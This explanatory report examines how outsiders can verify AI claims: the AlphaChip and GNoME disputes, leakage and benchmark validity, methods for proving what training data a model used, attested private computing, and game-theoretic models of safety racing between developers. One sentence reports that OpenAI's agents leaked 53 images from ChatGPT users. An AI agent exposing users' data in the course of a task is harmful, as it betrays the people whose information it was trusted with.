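Chip designers have to decide where to put large blocks such as memory, known as macros. A poor arrangement makes the wires longer and the signals late. In June 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system, later named AlphaChip, could do this job in under six hours and match or beat human experts on every key measure. AlphaChip learns by trial and error. It places the macros one at a time and then receives a score based on a quick estimate of the layout's quality. In later tests by outsiders, the estimate was

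proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

with each part on its own scale and lower totals being better.

Google released code in January 2022, but it kept most of its test chips secret, and two important parts of the code came only as compiled programs that people couldn't read. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt those parts and found that AlphaChip often did worse than simulated annealing, a technique from 1983 that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that improve it.

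In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google that the San Diego team had tested a weakened version of AlphaChip. The team had not let it practise on other chips first, as it is supposed to. They had also used 26 processes to collect training experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and tested on old chip technology. Skipping the practice was particularly serious, because learning from earlier chips is the method's main selling point.

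The San Diego team repeated the comparison and addressed most of these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which describes the position as of November 2025. They started from a pre-trained model that Google had released in August 2024, used 256 collection processes, trained for twice as long as Google suggested and added more modern chip designs. On Google's one public test chip, their AlphaChip run had a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's own published run, which suggests that they had set it up properly. Simulated annealing scored 0.750. That difference is about as large as the usual variation between runs, so it proves little, but annealing's wires were also 14% shorter.

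The San Diego team also tried three other designs, each in three chip technologies, for nine cases in all. Annealing had the lower proxy cost in six cases and the shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip had better timing in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five cases out of six. AlphaChip also used a lot of computing time, about 21,500 processor-hours on one design, which was 24 times as many as annealing.

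A win on proxy cost is weak evidence for either side. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, the rank correlation between proxy cost and the finished chip's timing was only 0.09, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the method itself. Goldie and colleagues report that three successive generations of Google's AI chips contained 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts. It is hard to believe that Google would knowingly put bad layouts into a multibillion-dollar product, but outsiders can't see what its engineers would have achieved with other tools. In a blind internal comparison on 20 blocks, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google can't name the programs because their licences prohibit public comparisons.

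Google also says that another of its teams replicated the results before the code came out. *Nature* investigated the paper and published an addendum in September 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as saying that little needed correcting. Cheng and colleagues reply that, as far as they know, nobody else had published a successful reproduction by November 2025. Secrecy was a problem on both sides. Goldie and colleagues say they asked the San Diego team more than ten times for the circuit files behind its first study and never received them.

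Both sides could be right about their own chips. A model trained on Google's designs may do well on Google's next design and worse on other people's. Independent work has confirmed that AlphaChip runs and produces usable layouts, but not that it is generally better than the alternatives. Its influence on research is easier to establish. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first system to treat chip placement as a trial-and-error learning problem, but notes that it learns inefficiently.

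### DeepMind's predicted crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced in *Nature* that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, 381,000 of them stable. In its publicity, the company compared the discovery to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

"Stable" has a precise meaning here. A compound is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into some mixture of other compounds:

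E(compound) − E(best competing mixture) ≤ 0

GNoME's neural networks proposed candidates, and a standard approximation from quantum physics supplied their energies. Whether a compound counts as stable depends on which competitors it is compared with, so it can lose that status when somebody finds a better one. The calculation also assumes perfectly ordered atoms at absolute zero.

DeepMind's main experimental evidence was that other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures. This shows GNoME can predict real crystals. But 736 is 0.2% of the 381,000 predicted structures, and nobody had tried to make most of the others, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about how often the predictions are wrong.

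In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the 381,000 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the compounds were minor variations on known ones, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements that would make them impractical. They also objected to the word "materials" for compounds with no demonstrated use. DeepMind stood by all the paper's claims and pointed again to the hundreds of structures that others had made.

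In a companion paper, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory, which had used DeepMind's data to help choose its targets, made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded that it had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. The Berkeley team defended the laboratory's performance but conceded that people could analyse the samples better than its software had. DeepMind didn't make the error, but GNoME has the same weakness because it predicts an ordered crystal even where nature would produce a disordered one.

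DeepMind published the stable structures but not the trained networks, so outsiders can check individual predictions but can't rerun the search. Outside work has since confirmed that the general approach works. Meta released more than 100 million energy calculations and a set of trained models in October 2024, and its models did better than GNoME on Matbench Discovery, a public test of predicting stability. It is therefore credible that GNoME found a very large number of promising candidates, but the comparison with 800 years of knowledge isn't credible, because a candidate becomes knowledge only when somebody makes the material or rules it out.

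### Errors that only the code reveals

Leakage occurs when a model's training or testing uses information the model wouldn't have in real use, or when the test cases don't represent the ones the claim is about. Contamination is one form of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews in which scientists had looked for such errors in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers.

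These totals can't show what share of all papers have the problem, because nobody drew a random sample. They are probably too low, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. In some fields the share was very high. One review of attempts to predict court decisions and other legal outcomes found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into eight types, in three groups. Researchers may fail to keep training and test data apart. They may give the model an illegitimate clue, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Or they may test on the wrong cases, such as new images of the same patients when the claim is about new patients.

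One common mistake is to choose a model's inputs by looking at all the data, including the test cases. Suppose a study has 40 patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 yes-or-no measurements that have nothing to do with the illness. Each measurement will match the diagnosis in about 20 patients by luck, but the best of the 1,000 will typically match in about 30. If the researchers pick that measurement and test it on the same patients, it will look 75% accurate, even though it will be right only half the time on new patients.

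Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Of 12 papers that shared their complete code and data, four had errors, according to *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*. Those four were the only ones that claimed complex machine learning did better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared. The two researchers could not have found any of the errors from the text of the papers alone.

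Peer review is thus a poor substitute for access to the code. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage. These surveys cover scientific research in general, much of it by academics, so they are not evidence that companies are especially careless. A claim that fails a check may still be true, or true in fewer circumstances.

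### Does the benchmark measure what its name suggests?

A researcher can rerun a test perfectly and still learn little if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded each benchmark's definition of the ability, choice of tasks and scoring method. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Many reused existing questions because they were convenient. If a mathematics benchmark reuses an exam that students sit without calculators, for instance, the numbers will be easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that the model can handle awkward ones.

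The review covers how people build benchmarks, but a poorly documented benchmark may still measure the right thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) instead examines the scores from 56 benchmarks, using two ideas adapted from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability should rank models similarly. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities should not rank them too similarly. If a "reasoning" benchmark ranks models exactly as a vocabulary quiz does, its name is probably misleading. Outsiders can do this analysis using only published scores.

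### What would help

Open-weight models help academics most with testing. Any researcher can run the same version years later, retrain it or study its internals. But the weights don't show how the company made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model's weights, data and training code, which shows that such disclosure is possible. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, acknowledges that open models are about four months behind closed ones, so a result from an open model may not apply to the best closed one.

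Computing time is the next obstacle. Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to pay for much more of it. The United States began a pilot of a national research resource in January 2024, and Britain opened a large public AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025. Universities can use such machines to rerun benchmarks or train small models, but not to repeat a company's largest training run. Nor could they easily get several million dollars' worth of computing for one mathematical problem. Researchers can instead repeat an experiment at several smaller sizes and see whether the effect grows or shrinks, though it may still change at full size.

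Researchers also need legal protection. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so an academic who tests them risks losing her account or being sued. In March 2024 several hundred researchers and others signed a letter asking companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish testing in good faith. A company that promises not to sue can still close a researcher's account, and a company that decides who gets free access can favour friendly researchers, so the letter also asked for independent review of such decisions.

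Researchers can also register an evaluation in advance, as Magesh and colleagues did with their legal questions. If publishing the questions would let companies train on them, researchers can instead publish a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. When they later release the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nothing has changed. Companies could do the same with the list of benchmarks they intend to report, which would stop them from choosing the flattering ones afterwards.

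Journals can make code a condition of publication, but they don't always enforce their own rules. In May 2024, *Nature* published DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, without its code. More than 1,000 scientists protested. DeepMind released the code that November and gave academics access to the weights on request. By then other groups had built similar systems from the published description, and some came close to its accuracy. Their success was better evidence for the method than rerunning DeepMind's own program would have been.

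### Reasons to withhold, and what outsiders can check anyway

Security is a good reason to withhold some models' weights, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold the prompts and grading code for an ordinary mathematics test.

Trade secrets also limit what academics can check. Google can't publish the designs of its newest chips just to settle an argument about layout software. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. The motive is understandable, but it doesn't make the companies' claims about that data more believable.

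Disclosure also takes time and can help competitors. Goldie and colleagues say that another team needed more than a year to release AlphaChip's code, partly because of export controls and links to Google's internal systems. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything, but IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a model has more to lose by helping its competitors.

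Many claims can be checked without the weights, and for some the weights wouldn't be enough:

| Claim | What outsiders need |
|---|---|
| The model gets a certain score on a benchmark | Access to a fixed version, and the questions, prompts and grading code |
| A chip layout has shorter wires | The layout, the circuit and standard design software |
| A predicted crystal is stable | The structure, and a new calculation or a laboratory |
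| A new training method caused the improvement | Training code, data and computing power, to train models with and without it |
| The safeguards survive retraining | The weights, or a service that lets outsiders retrain the model under supervision |

To make the first of these claims checkable, a company could keep the tested version of the model available for a few years and publish the grading code and the model's answer to every question. Outsiders could then recalculate the score, look for grading mistakes and put new questions to the same model.

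## How can a developer show what data it used?

A developer can show fairly convincingly that it trained a model on a particular dataset. Showing that it left other data out is much harder, and that is usually what customers and copyright owners want to know. The best methods for either depend on records that the developer must start keeping before training.

### Four claims about data

Suppose a chemist spends a year pasting notes on an unpublished battery coating into a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot could make four claims to her: that it trained the model on a licensed library of chemistry papers, that it didn't train on her notes, that nobody could read her notes while the chatbot was working on them, and that it has since deleted her notes.

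The claim about the library is the easiest to support, because training usually leaves traces in a model. The privacy claim is about the software on the company's machines, and a chip can provide evidence of what that software is. The deletion claim covers every copy of the notes, including backups.

The company's denial that it trained on the notes is the hardest claim to support. One clear trace of the notes in the model would refute it, but failing to find a trace proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. To prove the denial, the company would have to list all the data that went into the model and show that the list is complete.

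The definition of "her notes" also matters. The company might remove her name and train on the rest, or have another model turn the notes into practice questions and train on those. In both cases the recipe for the coating reaches the new model, even if the company can truthfully say that it never trains on data that identifies its customers.

### What companies say they do with chats

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what people type into individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out. The opt-out covers only new conversations. If someone who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on that whole conversation. Codex has a separate setting for training on full coding environments, and the ChatGPT opt-out doesn't change that setting. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from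 business accounts or from programs that use its models through the API.

Other companies have similar rules. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with consumer accounts whether it could train on their new chats and coding sessions. It said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed, and normally for 30 days if they didn't. Google said in its 2025 terms for the Gemini app that human reviewers read some chats, and that it could keep those chats for up to three years even if the user deleted them.

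OpenAI's terms are less clear about de-identified data, from which the company has removed names and other identifying details. *Your data never left your computer* (2026), a blog post, reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, has said the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that content OpenAI de-identified before a user asked to delete it may stay in the training data. OpenAI's help page on training doesn't mention de-identified data, so users can't tell from it whether the opt-out applies to that data.

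De-identification hides who wrote a chat, which protects people who discussed their health or marriage. It doesn't protect a chemist who shared a recipe, because others can use the recipe without knowing whose it is.

### Training-data summaries in Europe

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which includes a yes-or-no question about whether the developer trained on people's interactions with the model. The form makes no exception for de-identified chats, so a company that used them should presumably answer yes.

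A "no" would be valuable to the chemist because, since August 2026, a developer that breaks the rules has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But if the answer were "yes", she would learn only that the company had used somebody's chats. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the requirement, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but won't check whether the developer used a specific piece of content.

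The form is also deliberately vague in places, to protect trade secrets. Developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They must list only the top 10% of the website domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. Models released before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

Developers have disclosed even less than the form requires. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, graded most of the summaries C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No company had listed the websites it scraped. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so website owners couldn't check whether the archive contained their pages. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6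 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AIAL accepts that one summary might legally cover both if Sol was built on Luna.

### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

A company can rewrite an ordinary record after a dispute begins. A tamper-evident log prevents this by using hashes, the short fingerprints that researchers can also use to register their test questions in advance. The developer hashes the first document, then hashes each later document together with the previous result:

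h₁ = H(d₁), and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ∘ dₙ)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents, H is the hash function and ∘ joins two pieces of data. If the developer publishes the final value before training, it can't later change, add or remove a document without producing a different value.

A Merkle tree makes such a log easier to search. The developer combines the hashes in pairs and keeps combining the results in pairs until one hash is left. About 30 hashes are then enough to prove that a particular document is among a billion, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. If the developer sorts the documents by hash, it can also prove that a document is not in the log by revealing the two neighbouring entries that the document would fall between.

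This proves to the chemist only that the exact version of her notes she checked is not in the log. If the company deleted a comma or her name from them, the new version would have a completely different hash, and the log would correctly show that her original was absent. The log also records only what the developer chose to put in it, so the developer could train on another file and never log it.

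### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to tie the log to the finished model. The developer gives an inspector the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. The protocol works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number r into a seed, s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r).
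2. A public formula turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the documents.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
4. The inspector recalculates the seed from the data, and checks that the starting weights and the order match it.
5. The inspector takes a sample of the documents, perhaps 1%, and tests whether the model learned each one when the developer says it did.
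6. The inspector looks for suspicious jumps between checkpoints, retrains the model over those stretches, and checks that the weights come out nearly the same.

The seed stops a developer from inventing a training history for a finished model by choosing convenient starting weights or reordering the data. Researchers have forged such histories for small networks. With the seed, changing one character in one document changes both the starting weights and the data order, so a forger would have to start over.

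Step 5 relies on the fact that a model remembers a document best just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this with

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on document d

where W is a checkpoint and the loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer says that the model saw a document just before the ninth checkpoint, M should jump there and then slowly decline. Checking 1% of the data this way costs about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training, not counting any retraining.

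Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and found the same memory effect in models with up to 1 billion parameters. When they spliced two training histories together, the model's memory of earlier documents ended abruptly at the join. They also secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, and retraining that stretch revealed the addition.

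The protocol would probably not help the chemist, though. If her notes came to a million tokens and the company trained on 10 trillion, they would be one ten-millionth of the data. Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions and can't yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because nobody knows in advance what data the training will produce. Companies now rely heavily on this kind of training, and users' feedback can enter the model through it.

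Developers also won't want to hand over their data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a group of computers with no outside connection or permanent storage. The inspector would hold only hashes of the data and weights and learn only the result. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) would instead let trusted third parties see the secrets under a legal duty not to reveal them.

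### Why membership inference can't prove an accusation

An outsider with no access to the developer's records can still use membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, did this by training a second model to recognise how the first one behaves on its training data. With a language model, the usual clue is that it predicts the text better than expected.

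But the chemist needs to know how well the model would have predicted her notes if it hadn't been trained on them. To find out how often the test gives false positives, she would have to train the same model again without her notes, preferably many times. She doesn't have the rest of the training data, and couldn't afford to train the model if she did. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* that, for this reason, no membership inference test on ordinary text can provide convincing evidence against a commercial model.

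Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing the suspect text with texts that the model can't have been trained on. Articles published after the model's training are one option, but they mention new events, which alone may make them harder to predict. Unpublished drafts of the same text seem better, but the model may have learned details of the published version from other sources. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary J.K. Rowling who picks her hero's name at random and could just as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on her books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name appears all over the internet.

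Similar texts cause false accusations too. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that the tests often flag texts that merely resemble training data. If the chemist's coating builds on published research, the model may predict her notes well because it was trained on the same papers.

A short prompt that made the model print several sentences of her notes word for word would be much stronger evidence. Coincidence would be very unlikely, and she could rule out other sources if the notes had never left the chatbot. But models can learn the idea of a recipe without memorising the wording.

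### The canary test

A canary solves the comparison problem if the chemist prepares it in advance. She generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to put in her notes, and keeps the other 999 secret. A newspaper could do the same by hiding a string in a web page. When the company releases a new model, the chemist measures the probability the model assigns to each string and ranks all 1,000 by that probability.

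A model that never saw her string has no reason to prefer it, so it will rank the string first with a probability of 1 in 1,000. More generally, if there are N strings,

P(her string ranks in the top k | the model never saw it) ≤ k/N

She doesn't need to know what else is in the training data or train another model, because she made the random choice herself. The calculation assumes that her choice was truly random and that the string didn't reach the model another way, such as through her quoting it online. She also has to choose the model and the value of k before looking at the results. If 100 customers each ran the test on a model that had seen none of their strings, there would be a 9.5% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Two independent canaries would help, since both would rank first by chance only once in a million times.

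A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 doesn't mean that the company is guilty with 99.9% probability. Suppose she thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance the company had trained on her notes, and that a model trained on them would rank the string first half the time. A hit raises her suspicion to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 96%

while a miss lowers it only to about 2.6%. The test can therefore support an accusation much better than it can clear a company.

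A miss is even less reassuring if the company altered the text. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, includes a canary but describes it as only a tripwire, because paraphrased questions wouldn't contain it. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) notes that whoever holds the data could spot the canaries and remove them before training. De-identification software might also remove a canary by accident, since a random string looks like a password or an account number. The model would then be trained on the recipe without the canary. Many commercial chatbots also don't show users the probability of a given string, so the chemist might need the company's cooperation or a court order.

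Another option is a watermark, which spreads the signal through the whole text by slightly favouring words from a secret list. It is harder to remove by accident. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that it works when as little as 5% of the training text carries it, but even 5% is far more than one customer writes.

### Showing that data stays private in use

Customers may also worry about who can see their data while a service is running, and opting out of training doesn't protect them from a leak. In September 2026 OpenAI said its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It declined to say whether the images identified real people (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, Reuters).

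Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's use of remote attestation to support a privacy promise. Apple introduced the service in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Before sending anything, the user's device checks the servers:

1. It checks each server's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware.
2. It gets a report, backed by the server's security chip, containing hashes of all the software on the server.
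3. It compares those hashes with a public log to which Apple can add entries but from which it can't secretly remove them.
4. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it.

Apple designed the software to delete a user's data after sending the answer. Staff cannot log in remotely, and only a few approved kinds of logs and measurements can leave a server. The server discards its storage encryption keys whenever it restarts, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. Researchers can download the software and look for flaws that might undermine these protections.

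The device can confirm which program is running, but not that the program has no bugs. Researchers have to find those, and Apple publishes the source code for only part of the system. Apple may also take up to 90 days to publish software after adding it to the log, so a device may send data to a program that no outsider has examined yet. Users also have to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel server chips and forge the chips' reports, in an attack called TEE.fail. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud company's staff have.

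In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, which use Intel and NVIDIA chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, security hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software on any component that could leak user data, so one forged report shouldn't be enough to pass the check. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine in the service. It planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

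### Deletion and broken promises

Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. A company can come close by storing data only in encrypted form and then destroying the key, but this works only if nobody copied the key or the unencrypted data first. The law can force a company to keep data that its customers expect it to delete. Because of a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, OpenAI has kept some user data from April to September 2025 in locked storage, which only a small legal and security team can open.

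Deleting the chemist's notes also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. The surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without the notes, which no company would do for one customer.

Regulators have sometimes acted against companies accused of keeping data they should have deleted. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them. The company had to delete the photos, along with any face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that its Alexa voice assistant had kept children's recordings indefinitely and that the company hadn't fully honoured parents' requests to delete them. The same law against deceptive promises applies to chatbots, though neither case involved one. The FTC warned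 in 2024 that companies could also break the law by quietly changing their terms to allow AI training on data they already held.

An FTC investigation is more powerful than any test a customer can run, because the agency can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. But the agency usually needs a reason to open one.

### What would have answered the chemist?

Most of these methods work best when the company used her notes word for word, and worst when it used a cleaned-up version.

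| Evidence | Could it reveal use of her exact notes? | Could it reveal use of a de-identified or rewritten version? | Could it clear the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary | Only that the company used somebody's chats | Only that the company used somebody's chats | Yes, if the answer is "no" and true |
| Sorted log of hashes | Yes, if the company logged them | No | Only of logging the exact text |
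| Proof of training data | Yes, if the company declared them | Yes, if the inspector searched the declared data for the recipe | No, because it can miss small additions |
| Membership inference | It could raise suspicion | It could raise weaker suspicion | No |
| Canary | Often | Probably not | No |
| Attested service that keeps nothing | It would prevent the use | It would prevent the use | Yes, if the hardware and software are sound |

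The attested service would have given her the best answer, because a company can't train on notes it never kept. But she would have had to choose it a year earlier. It also wouldn't suit every product, since a chatbot that keeps nothing can't refer back to last week's conversation.

If the company did keep her notes, someone would have to search the training data for the recipe itself, including de-identified chats and text written by other models. An auditor could do this with the company's cooperation. Finding the recipe still wouldn't show that it came from her unless the company had recorded which account each piece of data came from, and good de-identification removes that information. A company that takes its customers' privacy seriously may therefore be unable to tell a customer whether it used her work.

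This may be why, in the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI at first couldn't rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge had helped its models. A day later it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That period includes August, when the pair completed their Euler proof, but not the earlier months of the project. OpenAI could have supported the denial with a hash of its training data published before those two months began and proof that it had added no data since.

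## Why do rival developers need evidence from one another?

An AI developer that spends three months testing a model for dangerous abilities may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. How careful it is willing to be therefore depends on what it believes about other developers, but from outside it can see little of how far ahead they are or whether they keep their safety promises. Evidence that a rival is careful makes it easier to be careful in return, but learning about a rival's progress can start a race. Even a rumour can do so, as when OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing that someone had solved two Millennium problems.

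### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to be careful or cut corners on safety, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives the value of each outcome to each company, with the first company's value listed first.

| | Second company is careful | Second company cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| First company is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First company cuts corners | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

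Both companies do best if both are careful. But a company that is careful alone gets nothing, because its rival takes the market.

Let p be the probability, in the first company's view, that the second will be careful. Care is worth 4p on average, and cutting corners is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Care is the better choice if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful will therefore cut corners, even though it would prefer both to be careful. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

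Evidence can prevent this. Suppose the first company starts at 50%, and an inspector then checks the rival's safety testing. Careful companies pass the inspection 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. If the rival passes, p rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

which is enough. The rival needs similar evidence about the first company, or it will cut corners anyway.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general version of this game while all three worked at OpenAI. They identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

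| Factor | Meaning in this game | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher p | Evidence of the rival's safety work |
| Shared upside | Care by both is worth more than 4 | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Care by one company alone is worth more than 0 to it | Customers who stay with a slower, safer company |
| Low advantage | Cutting corners against a careful rival is worth less than 3 | Fines and lawsuits |
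| Shared downside | Cutting corners together is worth less than 2 | Accidents that turn the public against the whole industry |

With these numbers, improving any of the four payoffs by one point lowers the required trust from two-thirds to one-half. Companies can therefore still cooperate without much evidence about each other if the payoffs are good enough.

Askell and colleagues recommend that rivals become more open gradually, so that neither risks much at any one step. They acknowledge that real companies choose among many degrees of care, and that it may be unclear whether a company has kept a vague agreement. They also assume that being first is worth a good deal. Companies have less reason to race if later ones can cheaply copy the leader.

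### When evidence isn't enough

Now suppose that cutting corners against a careful rival pays 5 instead of 3. Care is then the better choice only if

4p > 5p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2

which is impossible, because a probability can't exceed 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the rival is careful only tells a company that it can safely take advantage.

The companies now need a penalty as well as evidence. Suppose cutting corners costs a company k in fines on average, and p is the probability it assigns to the other company taking care. Taking care is then the better choice when p > 2 − k. An average fine slightly above 1 is enough if each company fully trusts the other, and one above 2 is enough whatever they believe. If inspectors catch only a quarter of offenders, the actual fine has to exceed 4 for the average to exceed 1. With better evidence, inspectors can catch more offenders,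 so smaller fines are enough.

Companies release models repeatedly, so retaliation can also serve as a penalty for cheating. Suppose two companies are careful until one catches the other cheating, after which both cut corners for good. Each values the next round at 80% of the current one. A cheat gains one point per round until the rival notices and loses two per round afterwards. Cheating then leaves a company better off only if the rival takes at least five rounds to notice.

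Nobody has measured whether the real payoff is closer to 3 or to 5. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places the companies in the harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma but argues that it gets the payoffs wrong, because racing endangers the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, evidence could achieve a lot without penalties.

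### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument against openness between rivals. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. All teams in a race have the same "enmity" e, which can vary between races. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

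Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, bitter rivals (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, milder rivals (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, disaster is least likely when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't work out how little safety they can get away with. When every team knows where all the teams stand, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% chance of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead takes no risk.

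This is a good reason to be careful about publishing progress, but not a reason to withhold evidence of safety practices. The teams in the model learn about capability but never make promises to each other. They also race only once, so none can respond to what another does. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which teams would need to reach an agreement.

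*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if either firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. In the simplest version of the model, the risk doesn't depend on how far ahead the AI gets. If profits in that version would grow by 20% a year with both firms racing and by 5% with both keeping pace with safety research, then pacing together is more profitable when racing carries a disaster rate above 15% a year. At low levels of risk, the firms always end up racing. At intermediate levels, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high levels, racing no longer makes sense for either firm.

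Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, the opposite of what the 2013 model suggests. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, just as slow detection makes cheating worthwhile in the repeated game.

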